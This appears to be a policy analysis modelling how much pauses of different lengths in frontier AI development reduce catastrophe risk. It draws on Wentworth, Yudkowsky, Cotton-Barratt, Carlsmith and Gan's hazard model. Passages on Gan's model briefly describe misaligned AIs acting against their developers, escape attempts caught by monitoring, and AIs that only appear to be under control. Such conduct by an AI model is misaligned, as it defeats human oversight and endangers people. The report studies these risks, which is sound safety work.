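The following calculation is this report's own extension of Wentworth's toy model. Suppose first that researchers can eventually find every flaw and that they fix each one they find. Wentworth's rates for the findable problems fit the formula 1/(*t* + 1) for the share still unfound after *t* weeks, which gives a half after one week, a quarter after three and an eighth after seven.

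Now suppose that there are 50 fatal flaws, and that researchers find each one independently of the others. The chance that they have found a particular flaw by week *t* is *t*/(*t* + 1), so the chance that none of the 50 remains is

(*t*/(*t* + 1))^50

This comes to about 2% after 12 weeks, 39% after one year and 62% after two. The curve rises gradually, and is steepest at around six months, when each extra week adds about one percentage point.

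The example also shows why Wentworth's remark about "a few more" problems can mislead. Between six months and 50 years, the share of flaws still unfound falls from about 4% to 0.04%, so researchers find few additional flaws. But when a single flaw is fatal, those few matter most, because finding them raises the chance that no flaw remains from 15% to 98%.

Some flaws may be unfindable, however. Let *r* be the chance that none of the fatal ones is. The chance of success is then *r* times the formula above:

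| Total time spent searching | *r* = 100% | *r* = 20% | *r* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 2% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 year | 39% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 62% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 83% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 91% | 18% | 0.9% |

Changing *r* multiplies every value in a column by the same factor. If developers would have had one year without a pause, a one-year pause adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success when *r* is 100%, about 5 points when it is 20%, and about a quarter of a point when it is 1%. A low *r* reduces the value of short and long pauses in the same proportion, so it is no reason to think that only a long pause helps.

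If each of the 50 flaws independently had a 20% chance of being impossible to find, as in Wentworth's model, *r* would be about one in 70,000, and success would indeed be a miracle. For *r* to reach 50%, each flaw's chance of being impossible to find could be no more than about 1.4%.

But flaws may not be independent. Whether researchers can find them might depend mostly on one thing, such as whether they can read an AI's reasoning reliably. If there is a 30% chance that they can read it reliably and that doing so exposes every flaw, *r* is at least 30%, however many flaws there are. Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and his critic is about whether hidden flaws are separate accidents or share a common cause.

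The number of flaws also matters. With 500 findable flaws instead of 50, the chance that none remains is less than 1% after two years but 38% after ten, so someone looking only at the first two years might think the line was flat.

A real step requires a sudden change in *r* itself. Suppose *r* is 1% until theorists complete the tools Wentworth hopes for, which takes 15 years, and then jumps to 80%. The chance of success is 0.6% after two years and still below 1% just before the tools are ready. Then it jumps to about 75%. This is close to a pure step view. It follows from believing that alignment depends on a theory that is of little use until it is complete, and it assumes that the completion date is fixed and known.

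### What supporters of a long halt think of short ones

Yudkowsky is perhaps the best-known opponent of short pauses, but in a TIME essay published on 29 March 2023 he wrote that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium." He also said he respected the people who had signed the open letter calling for it.

More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. In his essay, Yudkowsky suggested that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take at least half that time, or 30 years, even if "safe" means only that it does not kill literally everyone. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, without exceptions.

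On a strict step view with a required time of 30 years, a six-month pause would not reduce the final risk. Yudkowsky might have valued it for other reasons, such as the extra months of life or the chance that it would lead to a longer halt. But he probably does not hold the strict view, since he has elsewhere described the chance of success as a smooth S-shaped curve.

MIRI's treaty proposal has no fixed term either. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that before it ends, alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI should also be in place, along with a globally monitored project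 to develop AI with due caution.

Without a global agreement, countries could manage only far shorter halts. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

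A long halt would also have to restrict research. According to the proposal, the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, developers would need only about 1/243 as much. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs could therefore stay in force for decades but delay AI development for a much shorter time.

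Scher and colleagues write that a shorter pause of, for example, five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", though it might not be enough. They recommend preparing for a long halt because experts disagree about how hard alignment is. World leaders could end it early if alignment proved easier than expected.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers could safely shorten the halt by automating alignment research. Early human-level AIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The researchers accept that automation might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

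Some of their reasons for a long halt have nothing to do with alignment. Even if researchers solved it quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, similarly thinks at least one risk other than AI takeover probably requires a pause of several decades. For example, deciding how to treat AIs well may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard philosophical problem. Dai also criticises early safety researchers for paying too little attention to the possibility that nobody can solve alignment in time without a long pause.

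## How uncertainty about the required time gives short pauses value

Scher and colleagues recommend preparing for a long halt because experts disagree about how hard alignment is. That disagreement is also a reason to want a short pause if a long one is unavailable. Even if the step view is right, a two-year pause helps if two years turn out to be enough, and governments have to decide before anyone knows whether they are.

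Suppose that superintelligence is one year away and that alignment needs either three more years of work or eleven. Experts put a 20% chance on three years and an 80% chance on eleven. A ten-year pause would prevent catastrophe in both cases. A two-year pause would prevent it only in the first, which lowers the risk by 20 percentage points.

If these experts graphed risk against the length of the pause, the line would drop twice, at two years and at ten. If they thought alignment might take any number of years, the line would drop a little at each length and look like a slope. In reality there would still be a single drop, at a length nobody knows.

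### The value of a pause as a formula

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that alignment needs at most *t* years of work, counting from today. Let *b* be the number of years before superintelligence arrives without a pause, and *P* the effective delay. The chance that researchers finish in time is *F*(*b*) without the pause and *F*(*b* + *P*) with it, so the pause adds

*F*(*b* + *P*) − *F*(*b*)

This is the probability that alignment needs more than *b* years but no more than *b* + *P*. If it needs *b* years or less, researchers would have finished without the pause, and if it needs more than *b* + *P*, they run out of time even with the pause. The required time *T* is the total time alignment needs minus *b*, so the formula also gives the probability that *T* is above zero and no greater than *P*.

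People don't know *b* either, which smooths the step further. This uncertainty would give a short pause value even if everyone knew exactly how long alignment would take. Suppose it takes three years, and superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment between one and five years from now. Researchers then have a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a one-year pause raises it to 75%.

### When nobody knows the difficulty even roughly

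To use the formula, someone has to choose *F*. In a 2014 lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and a series of accompanying essays, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to choose it for problems of unknown difficulty. His examples of such problems include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, and writing down a concrete description of human values.

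Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty *D*. People solve it completely once they have spent *D* resources on it, and not at all before then. This is the step view applied to research in general. He then considers people who don't know *D* even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggests, as a rough approximation, that they treat *D* as equally likely to lie between 1 and 2, between 2 and 4, or between 20 and 40. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance of success by the time they have spent *z* is

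log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Each doubling of the total years of work therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success (logarithmic returns). Going from one year to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

For a pause, the resource is years of work and *b* is one year. The table shows how many percentage points a pause adds to the chance of success for two ranges of difficulty.

| Length of pause | Alignment needs 0.5 to 50 years | Alignment needs 10 to 100 years |
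|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 0 |
| 2 years | 24 | 0 |
| 5 years | 39 | 0 |
| 10 years | 52 | 4 |
| 20 years | 66 | 32 |

With the first range, the first added year is worth about 15 points, the second about 9 and the tenth about 2. A ten-year pause is much better than a one-year pause, but not ten times better. With the second range, the first nine years add nothing, because they only bring the total time available to the ten-year minimum. If alignment certainly needs less than one year, researchers finish before superintelligence arrives, and a pause of any length adds nothing.

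Matthew Barnett, who worries that a temporary pause might continue indefinitely, assumes that each additional year of a pause brings less benefit than the one before. He thinks the drawbacks could keep growing, so he considers an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one. The first column supports his assumption about the benefits, but the second contradicts it for the first decade or two, when a longer pause is worth more per year than a shorter one. His assumption is therefore reasonable only for someone who thinks alignment could turn out to be quick.

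### How far to trust the 15 points

The figure of 15 points depends on a range that nobody can justify precisely. Cotton-Barratt considers people so uncertain that they would give no tenfold range of difficulties more than about a 30% chance. Someone who is sure that alignment needs between 0.5 and 50 years is less uncertain than that, because half of the probability lies between 0.5 and 5 years. For people who meet Cotton-Barratt's condition, a doubling would be worth at most about 9 points.

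Alignment might also be impossible. Like the unfindable flaws in Wentworth's model, this possibility reduces the value of every pause by the same proportion. If its probability is 30%, the first year is worth about 10.5 points instead of 15.

The starting point of the count matters even more. Cotton-Barratt counts all the resources people have ever spent on a problem, whereas the table counts only years from now. Suppose that MIRI's two decades of work count, that researchers have worked at a constant rate, and that they will need at most another 50 years. The total is then between 20 and 70 years, and one more year is a small addition. A one-year pause adds about 4 points, and so does a second year. Ten years add 31. Returns hardly diminish, but the first year is worth only a quarter as much as before.

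However, researchers have not worked at a constant rate. Far more people study alignment now than in the 2000s, and they have much better models to study. If they could do as much useful work next year as the field has done in its whole history, they would double the total in one year. If they kept doubling it every year, each year of a pause would be worth as much as the one before. A short pause is therefore worth more when researchers can do a lot of work during it.

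Cotton-Barratt also says his model fails for tasks that combine a part of unknown difficulty with a long, predictable part that nobody can avoid. If the predictable part takes 1,000 units of work, the chance of success is zero until people have done all 1,000, however uncertain they are about the rest. Soares's example of four research projects that each take 25 years has the same structure. Nobody who believed alignment required those projects would expect a two-year pause to help, unless AI researchers could finish them sooner.

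### Yudkowsky's logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's "logistic success curve" for the chance of success comes from a 2022 essay on how to behave when failure is almost certain. The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

The curve is easiest to understand through odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Yudkowsky measures progress by the logarithm of the odds, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Doubling the odds then counts as the same amount of progress from any starting point.

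Such a curve arises if alignment succeeds whenever the research passes some threshold of quality, and people are uncertain how good the research will be. If their uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, each fixed improvement in the expected quality of the research multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The factor is the same wherever the threshold lies, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree on how much a year of research improves the odds.

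They would still disagree about how much the year is worth, because doubling the odds has very different effects on the probability:

- From even odds, it raises the chance of success from 50% to about 67%, a gain of 17 points.
- From a 1% chance, it adds about one point.
- From a chance of one in a thousand, it adds about 0.1 points.

Yudkowsky wrote that he fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed closer to 50%, because effort makes the most difference at those odds.

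Near the bottom of the curve, each added year of pause raises the chance of success by more than the year before. Suppose the chance starts at one in a thousand and each year doubles the odds. The first year adds about 0.1 percentage points, while the tenth raises the chance from about 34% to 51%. Someone this pessimistic can consistently say that a one-year pause is nearly worthless and a ten-year pause would be enormously valuable. But the first year still helps slightly, and the later years can't happen without the early ones. If the first year makes a second more likely, most of its value may come from that.

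### Many small steps instead of one

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that developers need enough time "at each stage of AI development" to ensure that the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. On his view, developers have a problem to solve at each stage, rather than the single problem and deadline discussed so far.

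Carlsmith would prefer something closer to a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to meet certain safety standards before building or releasing more capable models. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress and the race then resumes as before. The restraint would instead apply at each new level of capability. Once developers met the standard for the next level, a regulator would let them proceed, and research would start on the level after that. The standards could change, for instance if the restraint worked imperfectly and unapproved projects were catching up.

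If he is right, a required time of ten years might consist of many shorter ones. Two years could be far too short to align a superintelligence but long enough to make the next generation of AIs safe. Carlsmith concludes that "even limited or temporary success" at restraining AI development can help significantly. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, since researchers would start with the easiest problems.

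Dividing the work into stages does not by itself give a short pause a chance of preventing catastrophe. Suppose there are five stages, each of which certainly needs two extra years. If people get only two extra years in total, they pass one stage and fail at the next. The pause only delays the catastrophe, as it would if the work were a single stage that needed ten extra years.

If AI development happens in stages and people are unsure how long each one needs, a short pause at one stage can be valuable. Suppose there are three stages, and developers have a 60% chance of having enough time at each, independently of the others. Their chance of passing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A short pause that raises the chance at one stage to 80% raises the total to about 29%. But if developers have only a 1% chance of passing the final stage, the same pause at an earlier stage raises the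 total from 0.36% to 0.48%. Someone who thinks almost all the danger lies in the last step to superintelligence will therefore see little value in progress on the earlier ones.

Stages also help if passing one makes the next easier. Carlsmith wants any period of restraint to make room for alignment research by AIs. If two years are enough to produce AIs that can be trusted to do this research, those AIs could shorten every later stage. Making the restraint renewable would also help. Five agreements to wait two years might be easier to reach than one agreement to wait ten, because each would concern AIs that people could already foresee.

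In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, each with its own benefit. If their difficulties vary widely and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, the total benefit grows smoothly and roughly logarithmically with effort. In one of his models, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people work on all of them at once. They have solved 16 after 200 units of work, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000.

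Here the value of a pause does rise gradually with its length, and would even if everyone knew all the difficulties in advance. But this assumes that solving 81 problems is worth something when 19 remain. Safeguards for a contained AI meet that condition if each one prevents some accidents. On the step view, a partial solution is worth nothing against a superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt also notes that one part of a problem may carry nearly all of its difficulty, so that progress on the other parts helps only a little.

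### An objection from the ethics of buying chicken

The argument from uncertainty has a close counterpart in ethics. Suppose it would be better if everyone stopped buying factory-farmed chicken. A single shopper can object that one purchase never changes how many chickens farmers raise. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the shopper overlooks thresholds.

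Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders a new crate only when customers have bought 25 chickens. One purchase in 25 therefore causes an order of 25 chickens, and the rest have no effect. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing a new order, so buying one chicken increases the expected number ordered by one.

Most added years would not change whether researchers solve alignment in time, but one would, and nobody knows which. Each year added by a pause has some chance of being that year, so even a short pause has expected value.

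In Kagan's example, the argument depends on the shopper not knowing whether the next sale will cause a new order. If the butcher's counter had a light that was green most of the time and turned yellow when the next sale would cause an order, a shopper who saw green would know that buying a chicken would make no difference. The average effect of a purchase would still be one chicken, but the shopper would have better information than the average.

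Mark Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that real shoppers usually have such information. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month, so one extra sale could in principle cause him to print 5,000 more shirts. But a customer who knows the sales figures knows that her purchase is almost certainly not the 18,001st that month. Its expected effect is therefore close to zero, rather than the roughly one extra shirt that Kagan's reasoning might lead her to expect.

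Budolfson concludes that people's expected distance from the threshold matters most. If alignment researchers are like Richard's customers, and know that the threshold is at least ten years away, they should expect almost no benefit from a two-year pause. The table's 10-to-100-year column covers this case.

### When the objection defeats a short pause

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Budolfson is right about the T-shirts but deny that ordinary shoppers know as much as Richard's customers. They cite an estimate that if people bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more, an average of about 0.76 per purchase. Unless a shopper has reason to think that a particular purchase matters much less than the others, its expected effect should be similar.

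Part of this reply also applies to pauses. The gains from each year of a ten-year pause must add up to the gain from the whole pause. If ten years would add 50 percentage points to the chance of success, at least one of those years must add five or more.

But the years of a pause differ from chicken purchases because they come in a known order. A shopper can't tell whether a purchase is the 3rd or the 25th since the last order, but we know which year of a pause we are in. If alignment needs at least ten years, the valuable years are the later ones, and a two-year pause ends before they begin. Isaacs and colleagues say that their argument fails when someone knows that a particular purchase is especially unlikely to matter, and a pessimist about alignment sees the first year of a pause that way.

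So Budolfson's objection defeats a short pause if people have good reason to believe that alignment needs more than *b* + *P* years, but they need to be very confident of this. If someone gives a 90% chance to the 10-to-100-year range and 10% to the 0.5-to-50-year range, a one-year pause is worth about 1.5 points. At 99% confidence in the longer range, it is worth 0.15 points. Even the smaller gain could matter a great deal when the danger is human extinction, if the pause has few drawbacks.

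The formula gives a 10% possibility a weight of only 10%, so it does not make a short pause look good by assuming that the pause will work. Yudkowsky warns in his 2022 essay that people who face near-certain failure tend to make one comforting assumption after another, until they are planning for a world nothing like the real one. A pessimist can accept the formula and still think the result is too small to justify a pause.

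99% confidence would be hard to justify. Richard's customers have years of sales figures, but nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so we have no record of how long it takes. The best grounds would be a specific reason why the work cannot go faster. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares favour using a pause to make humans more intelligent, so that those humans can then solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that most versions of this plan would take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the biological methods, create the enhanced people, and wait for them to do the work. For anyone who thinks only this plan can succeed, *F* is almost flat for the first ten years.

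Even then, a two-year pause could contribute to a longer delay. Governments might extend it, or other measures might add more years. If alignment needs twelve years and people already expect to have eight to fourteen from all sources combined, two more could easily determine whether there is enough time. The objection is strongest if the two years are all the time there will ever be.

If no achievable delay would be long enough, the objection applies to long pauses as well. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a reply to Budolfson, makes a similar argument about shoppers. If so many people would have to stop buying meat that they could never reach the threshold, that is as much a reason against the collective effort as against one person's part in it. Similarly, someone who is certain that alignment needs 25 more years, and that governments will never wait more than ten, can't use the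 step view to argue for holding out for ten years instead of accepting two, because on that view both pauses fail.

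## The argument that safety builds up month by month

On the gradual view, each month of safety work makes catastrophe less likely. People who are unsure how long alignment will take also expect a longer pause to be safer, but only because of their uncertainty. If the gradual view is right, even someone who knew everything about the problem would expect a longer pause to reduce the risk. For instance, a company that gets better at monitoring its AIs will stop more of their attempts to escape. Each attempt it stops is one fewer chance of disaster, even if it doesn't stop them all.

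Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes this argument most explicitly in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. It covers the takeoff from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

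### Hazard and safety knowledge

The hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−*H*)

A hazard of 0.01 per month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if the world has survived the earlier ones. *H* can be greater than one because it is the average number of catastrophes there would be if the world could recover from each. A 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

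In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 per month to 1.20 per month at the end of takeoff, a rate that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Because AI helps speed up AI research, the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which contain three quarters of the danger.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard at every later moment by e^(−*S*). In the main version of the model, a month of research at the company's usual rate adds 0.086 to *S*. This cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, and about eight months of research halves it.

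Gan differs here from the step view, on which one remaining fatal flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe. In Gan's model, no flaw is certain to do so. Danger comes from many occasions when something might go wrong, and better safety methods make each less likely to end badly.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability. The longer a company runs a misaligned AI, the more chances the AI has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Gan compares the two to the dangers a mountaineer faces, some of which come with each day spent high up and some with each stretch of the climb.

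A pause postpones step hazard but doesn't remove it, because the company still has to make the same advances in capability afterwards. It also adds state hazard, because the company runs its current model for longer. A pause therefore reduces the total danger only if researchers learn enough during it to make those later advances safer.

### The value of one month

Suppose that a company pauses and later resumes exactly the development path it would otherwise have followed. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* the safety knowledge that researchers gain per month, and *w* the monthly state hazard of the current model. A short pause removes about *mA* of later hazard per month and adds *w* while the company waits. Its net value per month is

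*mA* − *w*

At the start of takeoff, *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086, and *w* is only 0.002 because the first model is not very dangerous. The value of a month is therefore 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard, so the first month of a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

For a pause of *P* months at the start of takeoff, the cumulative hazard is

*H* = *w*(1 − e^(−*mP*))/*m* + *A*e^(−*mP*)

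The first term is the hazard that the pause adds, which grows more and more slowly because researchers keep making the current model safer. The second term is the hazard after the pause, which is lower because of what they have learned.

| Length of pause | Hazard added while waiting | Later hazard | Total, *H* | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 75% |
| 3 months | 0.006 | 1.071 | 1.077 | 66% |
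| 6 months | 0.011 | 0.827 | 0.838 | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.018 | 0.493 | 0.511 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.024 | 0.175 | 0.199 | 18% |

The 75% and 40% figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the model to them. The other risks were calculated for this report from the same equation.

Over the first year of a pause, risk falls at a nearly constant rate of about three percentage points a month. The first year removes 35 points, and the second removes another 22. A pause doesn't have to reach any minimum length to reduce risk, so on these assumptions a government that can get only a three-month pause should want it, unless the drawbacks outweigh a nine-point reduction in risk.

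A month at the usual rate of safety research is worth less later in takeoff, because by then the current model is more dangerous to run and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. In Gan's scenario, its value falls throughout takeoff and becomes negative shortly before month 16. Just before the end, merely running the current model adds about 0.6 of hazard per month.

Companies can also build up safety knowledge faster, without a longer pause. The pauses in the table keep safety research at its usual 5% of computing power. If a company also gave safety the 50% it normally uses to make AI more capable, researchers would learn about twice as fast, and the first month would be worth 0.255. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start would lower the risk by 60 percentage points, to 15%, if the company then followed its original path a year late. If it instead used its larger stock of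 chips to catch up, the risk would fall by about 55 points.

A company can gain some of this protection without any delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research and keeps its development schedule the same. If the company does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. By the equation above, a pause with safety research at its usual rate would have to last about eight months to reduce the risk as much.

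### A pause in which nobody learns anything

If we learn nothing from safety research, *m* is zero and the value of a month is −*w*, because the pause only adds exposure. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would raise the risk only slightly, from 75% to 75.7%, but a one-month pause just before the end would raise it to about 86%.

These figures assume that the company's computing power stays fixed during the pause. The company would probably keep buying chips, and Gan shows that this can change whether a pause lowers the risk. With more chips, the company passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes, so it spends less time running each of those models. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the company waits but removes 0.201 afterwards, so the risk falls by 4.7 points even though nobody has learned anything. Starting the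 pause after about month 13 raises the risk, by 7.7 points if it starts at month 15.

It would be unwise to rely on this benefit. In Gan's model, a sudden burst of progress after a pause is harmless in itself, because step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance, depends only on how much progress is made. Many people worry that chips stockpiled during the pause will cause a dangerous burst, and Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk instead if rushing makes each advance more dangerous.

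### How a threshold comes back

The table has no threshold, but anyone who sets a maximum acceptable risk creates one. By this report's calculation, a government that will accept at most a 10% risk needs a pause of about 33 months, and one that will accept at most 5% needs about 47 months. A pause of this kind can't bring the risk down to 2%, however long it lasts, because running even the first model for so long adds almost 3% by itself. A two-year pause would remove more than three quarters of the risk but still leave it above 10%.

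The table is consistent with both Amodei's view that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk and Lifland's view that making the risk very small would take much longer. However, it does not independently support Lifland's view, because Lifland's own organisation supplied the two judgments it is based on.

Gan studies a different limit, a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The ceiling is 0.0492 per month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives an example of such a ceiling, a rule that no company may incur more than a 1% existential risk per month. It calls this level of risk enormously high and notes that US aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

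To find how much safety research such a ceiling requires, Gan starts with the most capable model in the scenario. If nobody had done any safety research, its state hazard would be 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months of learning at the maximum rate.

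A 12-month programme at that rate would cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 17, but would still leave it at more than three times the ceiling. The 17.2 months is also a minimum that no real company could achieve, because it assumes the company spends everything on safety research, which would leave nothing for building the final model.

Safety research proceeds at its usual rate during the pauses in the table, so they take much longer to meet the ceiling. The company already does some safety research during its 18 months at full speed, which leaves a final hazard of 1.20 per month. Reducing that to 0.0492 takes a pause of about 37 months. Each time a regulator halves the ceiling, the required pause grows by about eight months.

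The required time in this model depends on both how hard alignment is and what people demand. Someone who holds the gradual view but insists on a low limit will therefore sound like someone who holds the step view. They should still disagree about whether to accept a shorter pause when the required one is unavailable.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also leave the total risk high, because a moderate hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few. A hazard of 0.0492 in every month of a 30-month takeoff would add up to a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. The policies that Gan simulates do far better because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. But if safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan's fitted value, a company that slows down just enough to stay within the ceiling takes 52 extra months, and total risk rises from 75%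 to about 95%.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project estimates that if US companies stopped, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up. Gan therefore requires that no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, which limits takeoff to 30 months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the fitted value, the minimum learning time rises from 17.2 months to more than 30, and no policy can allow enough learning within the limit.

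Gan also describes a policy that can keep them. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing for two and a half years. The plan stays within the ceiling if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value. The risk is 8% at that productivity and 2% at the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy would succeed.

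A regulator therefore has to know something about how productive safety research is to make both promises, but can start without that knowledge if the only aim is to reduce the risk.

### Where the 75% and the 40% come from

The AI Futures Project gives both figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 40% is the risk under a safety-case regime, not under a pause. In that regime, outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's activities are, and the government caps that danger. Gan translates this into a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, which he calls a modelling assumption.

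The translation may overstate the benefit of a plain pause. Besides delaying AI, a safety-case regime would encourage companies to choose safer designs, monitor their models closely and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. But in Gan's equation, the entire improvement comes from a year of research.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project have since become more critical of the regime. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Companies would face great pressure to continue, so assessors would probably approve dangerous models based on confusing and unprincipled judgments. The 40% is best read as the result of a regime that works well.

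Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, are also less hopeful about a one-year delay. They propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid part of AI progress by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

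Suppose a one-year pause would leave a 55% risk instead of 40%. Refitting Gan's equation then gives a monthly gain in knowledge of about 0.048, a little over half the original value, and a two-year pause leaves a 37% risk instead of 18%. Risk still falls from the start of the pause, but each month reduces it by less.

No experiment can yet settle which value is better. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and Gan worked backwards from the two judgments to get the 8.3%. Amodei argues that current models are a gold mine for researchers, which is a reason to expect a higher figure than a few years ago, but his argument doesn't include one. In the companion paper, Gan describes the numerical results as a conditional scenario rather than estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

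Gan tests how much the unknown productivity matters. In the version where the company moves its freed computing power to safety and catches up afterwards, a 12-month pause lowers the risk by 55 points at the fitted productivity, 35 points at half of it and 21 points at a quarter. Such a pause also lowers the risk in every other version of the safety technology that Gan tries. But all the versions assume that safety knowledge reduces later hazard in proportion. Gan varies how steep that slope is, so the results can't show whether the step view is right.

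### Whether research keeps paying off

The main version of the model assumes a constant yield, so the twenty-fourth month of research on the same early AI system removes as large a share of the remaining hazard as the first.

Gan considers the possibility that stronger models make better subjects for research, but this assumption barely changes how much an immediate 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers the risk. The reduction is 59.8 points if the research yield triples by the end of takeoff and 60.2 if it stays constant.

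Gan does not consider the opposite possibility, that researchers run out of things to learn from the AI model they have, which is closer to what Wentworth fears. In Wentworth's toy model, researchers never find a fifth of the problems. If a fifth of the hazard in Gan's model likewise came from problems that research during the pause cannot reveal, a one-year pause would leave a risk of 49%, a two-year pause would leave 34%, and a pause of any length would leave at least 24%. These figures ignore the small hazard of waiting.

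Undiscoverable problems limit how far the risk can fall here, but the first year still removes 26 points. These problems matter far more in Wentworth's argument because he expects each remaining one to be fatal, whereas here each one only might be. The two views differ mostly over how likely an undiscovered problem is to cause a catastrophe, and much less over how many problems researchers will miss.

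### Whether old lessons protect later systems

Safety knowledge protects people only if it still applies to later models. In the main version, everything researchers learn from the first model applies fully to the last. If half the knowledge becomes useless as AI advances through takeoff, the best 12-month pause lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. If a change in the basic design of AI made all of it useless, the result would be the same as if nobody had learned anything during the pause.

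Fading knowledge can also make it worth waiting before pausing, but only if the yield rises too. With fading alone, the best time to start is about month two, and waiting until then gains almost nothing. If the yield also triples, the best time is just after month nine, and a pause starting then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for one that starts at once.

The ceiling is more sensitive to forgetting. When half the knowledge fades, Gan's plan of learning first and developing later can guarantee the ceiling only if safety research is slightly more productive than the fitted value implies. A short pause is therefore still valuable when a good deal is forgotten, but it may not be possible to guarantee the ceiling.

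### Danger after takeoff

Gan counts danger only until the end of takeoff. The justification is that AIs that outperform top experts and remain under human control could help align their successors. This argument resembles the hope behind handoff, and it fails if those AIs only seem to be under control.

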